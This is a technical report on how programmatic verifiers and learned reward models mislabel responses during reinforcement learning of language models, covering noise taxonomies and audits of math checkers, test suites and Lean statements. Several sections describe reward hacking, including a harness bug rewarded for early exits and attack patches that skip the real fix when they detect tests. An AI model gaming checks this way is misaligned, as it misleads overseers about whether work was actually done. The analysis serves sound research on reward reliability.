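# Error structures in programmatic verifiers and learned reward models

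## Verifiers, reward models and the classification of label noise

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response to a prompt, an automatic grader gives the response a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

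Most of these rewards come from two kinds of grader. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward model, a neural network trained on people's judgements of which response is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a programmatic verifier, which checks an answer or runs tests by a fixed rule. RLHF came first, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the later shift towards deterministic checks, naming the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the open training recipe Tülu 3 as landmarks.

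Programmatic verifiers and learned reward models both make mistakes, though opinions differ on how much verifiers' mistakes matter. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) dispute an earlier survey's claim that RLVR nearly eliminates reward hacking (measured reward going up while real quality stalls or falls) because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Their first example is a checker that compares strings, which may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers and reject a correct one. Statisticians studied a similar problem decades ago in mislabeled training data, and classified label errors by what the errors depend on. That classification applies partly to rewards, but it breaks down once the policy begins to determine what the grader grades.

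### Two ways to make a reward

A programmatic verifier takes a prompt x, a response y and a trusted reference, such as an answer key or a test suite, and returns 1 or 0. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer from the response, normalises its format and tests whether it equals the key. For a coding problem, it runs the submitted program against unit tests, which compare the program's output with an expected output. For a formal proof, a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects the whole proof. For GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) simply extracts the chosen letter with a series of text-search patterns and compares it with the correct letter. This process gives no partial credit, so a program with one wrong edge case gets 0, the same score as a program that does nothing.

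To train a reward model, developers collect prompts with two responses each and ask raters which response is better. They take a pretrained language model, put a small network on top of its last layer so that it outputs a single number, and adjust the weights so that the responses raters preferred score higher. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this method, in which the two responses may come from people or from a language model.

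The Bradley-Terry model links the numbers to the choices. It assumes, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, that each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Writing each strength as e to the power of a score, pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), lets the score take any real value and turns the formula into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

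where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. For a comparison in which the rater chose response y_w over y_l, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). It is 0.13 if the model already puts the chosen response ahead by 2 points and 2.13 if it puts the chosen response behind by 2, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly do most of the work.

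This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. A score of 3.7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the scale has no point at which a response becomes correct. Disagreement among raters is also normal under this model, because the lower-scored response has some probability of being preferred.

A learned grader falls between a programmatic verifier and a reward model. It is a language model that developers prompt or train to judge whether a response matches a reference or meets a list of criteria. It often returns a yes or no, like a verifier, but it computes that answer with learned weights, like a reward model.

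### From rewards to advantages

Most current work on RLVR trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor in RLHF, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, and by the account in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* this roughly halves the memory and computing cost of training. In its place GRPO uses a comparison within a group. The policy writes G responses to the same prompt, the grader scores each, and response i receives the advantage

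Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, allow the scoring step to use either a programmatic rule or a learned reward model. Nothing after that step depends on which it was.

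If the verifier accepts two responses in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier also wrongly accepts a third, all three accepted responses have an advantage of about +1.29. The wrong response is then reinforced as strongly as the two correct ones, which are reinforced less than before. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

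Subtracting the group mean cancels any error that adds the same amount to every response's reward, whether it comes from a poorly written test suite or from a reward model that scores responses on that topic too high. An error can do harm only if it differs between responses to the same prompt.

### True reward and two error rates

Errors can only be defined against a standard. Let r* be the true reward, the one the designer intends, and r̃ the reward the grader gives. As Gupta and Joshi point out, r* is already a choice. If a program gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer reached through bad reasoning, that reward is right if the designer wants correct final answers, but an error if the designer wants valid reasoning.

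With yes-or-no rewards there are two ways to be wrong. A false positive accepts a wrong response, and a false negative rejects a correct one. Their rates are

ρ₊ = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0) and ρ₋ = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1).

The denominators are easy to misread. ρ₊ is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, which can be small while a large share of the accepted responses is wrong. If errors depend only on whether the response is correct, the average reward for a response of given true worth is

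E[r̃ | r*] = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) r*.

A correct response thus earns J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ more than a wrong one. Statisticians call J the Youden index, after a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0 the grader accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and below 0 it accepts wrong ones more often. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO removes the constant ρ₊ and leaves J as the signal. Under assumptions that suit random flips, Rad and colleagues derive from this that the sign of J determines whether training improves the policy.

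These definitions fit a reward model badly because it has no threshold between accepting and rejecting. Its error is a quantity, r̃ − r*, which matters for the policy when it differs enough between two responses to rank the worse one higher. For numerical labels, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish additive noise, where a random amount independent of the input shifts the label, from instance-dependent noise, where the wrong label is a function of the input. The same distinction applies to yes-or-no labels, with finer categories.

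### Three kinds of label noise

In supervised learning, a program learns to classify from labeled examples, and some labels are wrong. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, describe label noise with four variables: the features X of an instance, its true class Y, the label Ỹ that the learner receives, and E, which is 1 if the label is wrong. They classify the noise by what E depends on.

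Under noise completely at random (NCAR), E does not depend on any other variable, so each label is wrong with the same probability p. With more than two classes, the wrong label is drawn uniformly from the incorrect classes. In the binary case, both classes have the same error rate, so a verifier has ρ₊ = ρ₋ = p and J = 1 − 2p. At p = 1/2, J is 0 and the labels carry no information.

Noise at random (NAR) lets the error depend on the true class, though still on nothing else about the instance. Frénay and Verleysen give a medical example. Doctors may confirm a disease in patients by biopsy but use a weaker test on healthy controls, for whom a biopsy would be too invasive, so errors gather among the controls. Other authors call this class-conditional noise. A transition matrix describes it completely. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an instance of class i receives the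 label j, and each row sums to 1. For a verifier the matrix is small:

| | Verifier returns 0 | Verifier returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong response | 1 − ρ₊ | ρ₊ |
| Correct response | ρ₋ | 1 − ρ₋ |

Its determinant, (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋, simplifies to 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which is J. When J = 0, the matrix has no inverse, so no calculation on the noisy rewards can recover the true average.

Under noise not at random (NNAR), the error also depends on the features, so each instance has its own matrix. Labels are wrong more often near the border between two classes, or in regions where experts have seen few cases. Frénay and Verleysen warn that the average error rate can be almost zero even when errors are concentrated in certain regions, which applies directly to verifiers. They recommend looking at the error probability for each instance and class instead. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled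 examples* (2025) gives the example of crowdsourced labelling, where a worker's random slip is NCAR and a picture that most people misread is NNAR. The random slips are probably easier to repair.

The names come from the theory of missing data, where Donald Rubin distinguished values missing completely at random, at random, and not at random. Frénay and Verleysen adapted a later account by Schafer and Graham. The two schemes correspond only loosely. A survey answer is missing at random if its absence depends on other things the analyst can observe, such as the respondent's age, whereas a label is noisy at random if the error depends on the true class, which nobody observes.

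Nor do all authors draw the lines in the same place. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, borrows the three terms but cautions that they are not a "universally accepted three-way partition", and moves one of the borders:

| What decides whether a label is wrong | Frénay and Verleysen | Diochnos |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, at one rate | NCAR | NCAR |
| Chance, at a rate set by the true class | NAR | NAR |
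| Chance, at a rate set by the instance | NNAR | NAR |
| An adversary's choice | outside the scheme | NNAR |

The difference affects how a verifier with a loophole is classified. Frénay and Verleysen assume that errors are random and independent, and they set malicious labelling aside. In their scheme the loophole is NNAR because the error depends on a feature of the response. For Diochnos it would not be NNAR, because there is no adversary. This report uses NNAR in Frénay and Verleysen's older sense, which is more common in work on verifiers.

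Song and colleagues found that most methods for training on noisy labels assumed the simpler case, in which noise is independent of the instance. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, acknowledged that nobody had yet established when each type of noise is realistic. A recent experiment suggests that the noise rate alone does not predict the harm, even with a fixed dataset. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, blurred, distorted or blanked out parts of images and table entries, then had a pool of classifiers label the damaged versions. On some of the resulting datasets, two popular noise-handling methods failed in ways that they did not when fallible labellers produced noise at comparable rates.

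### One thousand programs

In reinforcement learning, a verifier's error rates alone don't determine what share of rewards go to wrong programs. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs for a set of coding tasks, 200 correct and 800 wrong. The verifier accepts every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones, so ρ₊ = 10%, ρ₋ = 0 and J = 0.9. The policy receives 280 rewards, and 80 of them (29%) are for wrong programs.

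Those 80 wrong acceptances could arise in many ways. One verifier might accept each wrong program with an independent one-in-ten chance. Another might have a bug in its test harness that records a pass for any program that exits early with a success code, which we assume 80 of the 800 wrong programs and none of the correct ones do. Counting errors on this batch can't distinguish the two verifiers, but grading the batch again can, because the random verifier will accept a new set of about 80 wrong programs while the buggy one will accept the same 80.

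If the 1,000 programs are treated as one large group, the mean reward is 0.28 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so an accepted program gets an advantage of +1.60 and a rejected one gets −0.62. Under the coin, any wrong program has an expected advantage of 0.1 × 1.60 − 0.9 × 0.62, or about −0.40, so training makes all wrong programs less likely. Under the bug, programs with the early exit get +1.60 every time, the same as a correct solution.

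The result depends on how training redistributes probability. In the simplest case, training increases the share of every kind of program with an above-average expected reward by the same factor, and the share of the rest shrinks. The table shows the make-up of 1,000 new programs at four levels of true accuracy.

| Correct | Wrong | Wrong but accepted, independent flips | ρ₊, flips | Wrong but accepted, early-exit bug | ρ₊, bug |
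|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 80 | 10% | 80 | 10% |
| 400 | 600 | 60 | 10% | 160 | 27% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 240 | 60% |
| 714 | 286 | 29 | 10% | 286 | 100% |

In the last row the buggy verifier accepts everything, so all advantages are zero. J has fallen from 0.9 to 0, and accuracy stays at 71% while the measured reward is 100%. With the coin, J is still 0.9 and accuracy can keep rising. Proportional growth is a simplifying assumption, and a real run could end better or worse. If an early exit is much easier to write than a working program, it could crowd out correct code altogether. ρ₊ also rises in actual training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built a verifier that accepted near misses in arithmetic, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

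### When the policy supplies the instances

The taxonomy of label noise assumes that instances do not depend on the labeller or the model being trained. If a labeller mistakes blurred photographs of dogs for cats, the photographs do not become more blurred. In reinforcement learning, an instance is a prompt together with a response written by the policy, so each policy update changes which instances the grader will grade next.

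A fixed grader, moreover, has no error rate on a single response. The buggy harness accepts a given program every time or never, so for any one wrong response the probability of error is 1 or 0. A rate appears only after averaging over the responses that the current policy π writes:

ρ₊(π) = Σ π(y|x) V(x, y) / Σ π(y|x), with both sums over the wrong responses y to prompt x.

Training changes the policy π but not the verifier V, so the rise from 10% to 100% in the table occurred with the same verifier throughout. The transition matrix from the previous pages therefore describes a verifier and a policy together, at one moment. Rad and colleagues allow for this by writing the error rates as functions of time and treating their equation as giving the direction of learning at each instant, but the theory does not predict how those rates will change.

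The same holds for a reward model once its weights are frozen. Its training data may contain random noise, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, which is NCAR. Training builds that noise into the weights, and from then on the model's score is a fixed function of the text, so the same response always gets the same score. One reward pipeline can therefore have NCAR noise in its human comparisons and NNAR error in the scores it gives the policy's responses. Some graders are random, such as a language-model judge that samples its verdict or a test that sometimes times out on a busy machine, and for those the probability of error on a single response lies between 0 and 1.

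A grader's error rates can drift even when no model is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a verifier without a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models, so ρ₊ rose from 32% to 83%. Stronger models presumably make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi observe that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs. They call the drift a hypothesis for verifiers with a reference answer, since the main evidence comes from verifiers without one and from outside reinforcement learning.

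*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, distinguishes between two uses of a grader. When a grader ranks or filters candidates made without access to its score, its errors average out over the collection. When the score serves as a training reward, optimisation amounts to a search for inputs where the score is wrong, and one rare region of error can make the score unusable. The distinction is sound, but a rare region has this effect only if the search reaches it.

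In the example, a correct program and an early exit both receive a reward of 1, and nothing in the training log distinguishes them. More generally, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what one can observe during RLVR is not in general enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct responses. Frénay and Kabán cite a similar, earlier claim about label noise, that nobody can detect wrong labels without making assumptions about them.

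Classifying the policy as an adversary does not make a buggy harness fit the taxonomy. Diochnos distinguishes malicious noise, where an adversary corrupts examples when chance provides an opening, from poisoning, where the adversary also selects which examples to corrupt. Neither describes the harness, because its errors were in place before training began and the policy shifted toward outputs that the harness misgrades.

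### Persistence, scope and reachability

Three further properties of an error help to say whether that movement will happen.

Persistence is the chance that a response with the same feature receives the same wrong verdict. It equals the base rate for independent flips and is 1 for the early-exit bug. If a wrong response with some feature is rewarded with probability q, its expected advantage is positive only while q exceeds the group's average reward. At q = 0.1 and an average of 0.28, the advantage is negative from the start, so the coin in the example did no lasting harm. At q = 0.5, it is positive early on but stops being positive once the policy earns more than half of the available reward by other means. This agrees with a result from Egashira and colleagues, in which a keyword that triggered a false reward every time ruined the policy, but the policy did not exploit the same keyword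 when it triggered one 50% of the time.

Scope is the range of tasks on which the error occurs. A wrong entry in an answer key is fully persistent, but it rewards only one wrong answer to one question. The early exit works on every task that shares the harness. Because all tasks update the same weights, a habit that is rewarded on thousands of tasks is reinforced by each of them. Scope matters for false negatives too. If a checker rejects one notation, the policy can use another, but a checker that rejects every answer from a domain removes all signal there. Egashira and colleagues note that training on that domain can then at best stall.

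Reachability is whether the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to act on it. With eight responses per prompt, a pattern that appears in 5% of responses turns up in about a third of groups, and one that appears in 0.1% of responses turns up in fewer than 1% of groups. Training cannot reinforce a pattern that never appears. Rad and colleagues prove for their model that training cannot create a kind of response to which the policy gives zero probability. They discuss correct solutions, but the same mathematics applies to loopholes.

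Gupta and Joshi's terms "random", "systematic" and "exploitable" fit these properties. A random error is independent of the prompt and response, given whether the response is correct, which covers NCAR and NAR. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, and falls under NNAR. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. The equivalent for a reward model is a feature that raises the score more than it improves quality.

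The first two terms describe the grader. Exploitability also depends on the policy, so the same error can change category with a different model. Egashira and colleagues rewarded any output that contained the word "python", whatever the answer. Two base models without instruction tuning collapsed under that rule. A small instruction-tuned model never wrote the word during training, and its learning curve resembled that of a run with a perfect verifier.

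## What programmatic verifiers get wrong

Most verifier errors follow from how the program scores responses that its rules do not cover. An answer matcher gives no reward unless it can match the response to the key, so it tends to err by rejecting correct answers in an unfamiliar form. A test suite gives full reward unless some test fails, so it tends to err by accepting wrong programs whose faults no test reaches. Both tendencies have exceptions, and on large software projects test suites reject correct work so often that the tendency is a poor guide.

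### Answer matchers

Measuring how often a matcher rejects correct answers requires answers known to be correct. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems using changes that cannot alter an answer's value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, and ran the results through four checker configurations. Any rejection is therefore an error, and nobody has to judge the answers. Two of the configurations are settings of one open-source library, math-verify, which can read answers either as LaTeX (a typesetting notation for mathematics) or as plain expressions.

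| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

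The two math-verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In Xin's audit, a trailing full stop or line break caused far more failures than hard notation, although earlier work had attributed such failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. The cascade accepted every rewrite it could parse and failed only by crashing, but in training a crash would normally deny a correct answer its reward, just as a rejection does.

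These percentages are more useful for finding faults than for estimating ρ₋, the share of correct responses a verifier rejects in training, because models write some variants more often than others. Xin also scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four figures are based on somewhat different sets of rewrites.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, used real model output instead. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and graded them with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly formatted final answer. Two other language models then re-graded these rejections, and Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. A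 manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. Correct responses were most often wrongly rejected because of ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and then in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, so it differs from ρ₋, which is measured over all correct responses. The rejected responses were about a quarter of the roughly one million the model wrote. If the checker accepted most of the rest, ρ₋ was somewhere between 10% and 20%. Policies still lose a lot of reward at that rate, and the loss grows on harder problems. When Xu and colleagues trained policies on 5,000 difficult problems from the same collection, false negatives made up about 20% of all responses.

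Wrong acceptances are much rarer. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right. Xin's audit found one source of wrong acceptances in the cascade, which treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than one part in 10,000. This tolerance is sensible for rounded decimals but not for whole numbers. If the answer to a counting problem is 45,360, the cascade accepts any whole number from 45,356 to 45,364. When Xin added 1 to each reference answer, the cascade rejected every altered answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. The other three configurations rejected all the altered answers.

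### Test suites

A test suite checks a program on only a few inputs, so it can pass programs that fail on others. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, using HumanEval, then the standard coding benchmark, which had 164 tasks with fewer than ten tests each on average. Their tool, EvalPlus, generated new inputs by asking ChatGPT for difficult cases and mutating them, then compared each program's output with that of the reference solution. With 80 times as many tests, the largest drop in measured success rate among 26 models was 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts per task the metric allowed.

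One incorrect program that ChatGPT wrote was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The elements happened to stay in order on the original test inputs, so the program passed those tests.

Adding tests does not always show whether a program is correct. Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong. For MBPP, a similar collection of short Python tasks, Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones proved wrong on inspection.

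Current training uses larger tasks, which SWE-bench and its successors take from the history of open-source projects. The model receives a code repository and an issue (a bug report or feature request) and writes a patch. Hidden tests from the change that originally resolved the issue then grade the patch. The developers' own fix, called the gold patch, serves as the reference.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for wrong patches that pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human experts had screened for faulty tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass the tests without resolving the issue, and Rajan compared every passing patch with the gold patch on further inputs. In 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. One such patch skipped the real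 fix when it detected that either of two tests was calling it.

With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs rose to 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. It also depends on what information the attacker has. Both models had access to the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and without those lines Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently is also not necessarily wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the two headline rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. On R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, Rajan found between 2 and 4 vulnerable tasks out of 16. The number is uncertain because the attack patches for two tasks were no longer available in full.

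Rajan also looked for wrong fixes among patches that had passed their tests and were not deliberately written to be wrong. The first set was 873 patches from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent whose developers kept solutions because they passed. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the gold fix on a case the issue describes. A language model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. The same procedure on R2E-Gym's training data gave 5.4%. No person labeled these cases, and a second model's review of the 873 patches put the share of wrong fixes at about 10%.

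### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified also rejects correct patches. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working patch that names the function differently fails. In another, the tests cover all three bugs that the original change fixed, but the task description includes only one. The 138 tasks were selected for difficulty, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark, but that rate would be about 16% even if the other 362 tasks were flawless.

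A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Overly strict tests are among the main faults, but human reviewers also found tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes in 9.4% of all tasks.

The most detailed evidence comes from SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks made for training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models from two families judge each test assertion against the issue. When either flagged an assertion as too strict, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in the disputed detail, and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a fix the models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers examined 45 flagged assertions without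 knowing the models' verdicts. For 33 of these, both agreed that the task did not determine the disputed detail. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower than 55%, but it is still large.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for incorrect patches among those that passed the tests on tasks that had survived this check. They counted a patch only if both model families judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke existing behaviour. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% met that standard, and the models could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. This result is a share of patches and the earlier one is a share of tasks, so comparing them does not show which error is more common. But the two results show that repository tests produce false negatives as well as false positives.

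Zhang and colleagues point to the task description to explain why these tests reject so much correct work, whereas HumanEval's tests mostly accepted incorrect work. A competitive programming problem specifies which outputs are correct, but a GitHub issue omits many details because its author was writing for colleagues who could ask. The tests were written later for one particular fix, and they can depend on that fix's function names, error messages and design choices. Task collections usually check only that the gold patch passes and the unmodified code fails, which shows that the reward is attainable but not whether the tests accept other correct patches.

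Tests written by language models can be worse. Rajan asked a model for tests that would block the attack patches and ran each test on the gold patch first. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed when run on the gold patch. The faults included wrong import paths and an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. The tests came from only 11 tasks, so the rate may differ on other tasks. Still, a developer who added these tests unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Gupta and Joshi conclude from cases like this that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family of verifier it belongs to, and the evidence from SWE-Gym supports this conclusion.

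### Proof checkers

A proof checker is the strictest of the common verifiers. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, and a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. But the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes a particular formal statement. A person, or more often a language model, has translated that statement from an ordinary mathematics problem, and the kernel can't detect a mistranslation because it has no access to the original.

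*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five Lean benchmarks for faults in the translation of problems into Lean. Some arise from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero returns 0. A formula copied faithfully from a textbook can therefore mean something else in Lean. Other faults are omissions, as when a problem asks for an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the formal version includes only the inequality.

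Automatic checks of about 10,000 problems raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them a machine-checkable certificate shows that the statement is defective. Neither number is an error rate, because the warning total counts several versions of the same benchmark separately, and half of the 398 come from one benchmark whose files declare axioms, which a prover can cite instead of proving anything.

An error in the formal statement can cause both false positives and false negatives. If the statement is weaker than the problem, the checker accepts a proof that leaves the problem unsolved. If the hypotheses contradict each other, anything follows from them and a trivial proof passes. If the statement is false, no proof can pass, even if the prover can solve the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved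 any of the originals, but they solved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones.

Software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let a search command report success without a kernel-checked proof, and at least three published proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. These are ordinary false positives, like those caused by a bug in a test harness.

### Wrong reference answers

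A matcher or test suite can work as designed and still give wrong rewards if the reference is wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15 but the answer key lists 12. The matcher rejects every response that answers 15, so ρ₋ = 1 on this problem, and it accepts every response that answers 12. Then J = 1 − ρ₊ − 1 = −ρ₊, which is negative if the policy ever answers 12. A verifier that does very well on average can still have a negative J on individual problems.

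Such errors are common in the datasets that people have checked. Gupta and Joshi collect estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded reasoning steps, are wrong. The rate was higher in BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark for text-to-SQL, where a model translates a question into a database query. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a re-verified version in which experts corrected 161 of 498 items (32.3%). Many of those errors were in the question or its background information. In a variant that corrects only the reference queries, experts changed 16.1% of items, according to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026). Both figures are for an evaluation set, and the data that models train on remains largely unverified.

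Wrong reference answers are most common among the problems that look hardest. *RREDCoT* (2026) describes a manual inspection of a mathematics training set compiled from other, supposedly curated collections. Almost all the simple-looking questions that were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution had wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among faulty tests. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that their base model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When developers choose training problems by pass rate, verifier errors may therefore partly determine which problems they choose.

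### Classifying the errors

Nearly all these errors are deterministic, so they recur on every rollout (sampled response). In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies against MBPP's original tests and contrasted these recurring errors with the usual experiments on noisy rewards, which draw new random errors at each attempt.

An average false-positive rate can hide which answers a verifier gets wrong. When Xin raised 1,287 reference answers by 1, Xin's cascade accepted 16.0% of the altered answers. It accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more and none of the other 1,081, so the 16.0% is just the share of references in the sample that were that large.

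Programmatic verifiers' error rates vary within a class, so their errors are noise not at random (NNAR). Noise completely at random (NCAR) and class-conditional noise (NAR) both require a uniform error rate within each class. In its LaTeX setting, math-verify rejected 37.2% of correct answers rewritten with different whitespace or punctuation, but none of those rewritten with an unreduced fraction. In SWE-Gym, the error rate depends on the task. Class-conditional rates describe only the average over a given set of responses.

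Within NNAR, the errors differ in scope, and most of the types below are confined to a single task.

| Source of error | Direction | Where it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised notation or punctuation | Rejects correct answers | Every task with answers in that form |
| Tolerance too loose for whole numbers | Accepts wrong answers | Every task with a large whole-number answer |
| Missing test | Accepts wrong programs | Usually one task |
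| Test of an unstated detail | Rejects correct programs | Usually one task |
| Mistranslated formal statement | Either | One theorem |
| Wrong reference answer | Both at once | One task |

Errors may also cluster within the groups of responses that GRPO compares. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and estimated the correlation between verifier errors in the same group. A correlation of 0 would mean that an error on one response doesn't change the chance of an error on any other, and 1 would mean that the verifier gets all eight wrong or none. The estimate was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. Eight responses with that correlation carry as much information about verifier error as 1.7 independent ones, by a standard formula from survey sampling (8 / (1 + 7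 × 0.53) = 1.7). The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for answers with square roots.

This is weaker evidence against class-conditional noise than it appears, because differences in prompt difficulty can also produce correlated errors. Under class-conditional noise, errors are independent once one knows which responses are correct. Suppose a policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, and a verifier independently rejects each correct answer with 30% probability. All the errors then fall on the solved prompts, and the pooled correlation is 0.18. Xin acknowledges this confound and does not claim to have refuted independence given the prompt. The estimate also relies on rule-based verdicts and reference answers rather than human labels, which makes it harder to separate clustered verifier errors from clustered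 wrong responses. The uneven error rates across answer forms and tasks are stronger evidence for NNAR.

If errors do cluster within groups, their main effect may be lost training signal. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct and the verifier rejects them all, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the verifier rejects only the two that use an unusual notation, training pushes the policy away from that notation. When Xin recomputed the advantages under four rule-based configurations, switching from one to another reversed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups. However, the four configurations mostly agreed, so the comparison could not detect errors they shared.

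## What learned reward models get wrong

A learned reward model can have errors in its training labels or in the function fitted to them. Raters sometimes mark the worse of two responses as better, which is what people usually mean by noisy preferences. The fitted function, however, makes the same error every time it scores the same text. It may rank responses correctly despite some wrong labels, or misrank them even when every label was right.

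### From labels to scores

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, padded one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that share corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in favour of the short answer. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat labelling as two stages: the rater forms a preference, and then something such as a distraction flips the recorded label with probability ε. If a share p of careful raters prefers the short answer, the share in the data is

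(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

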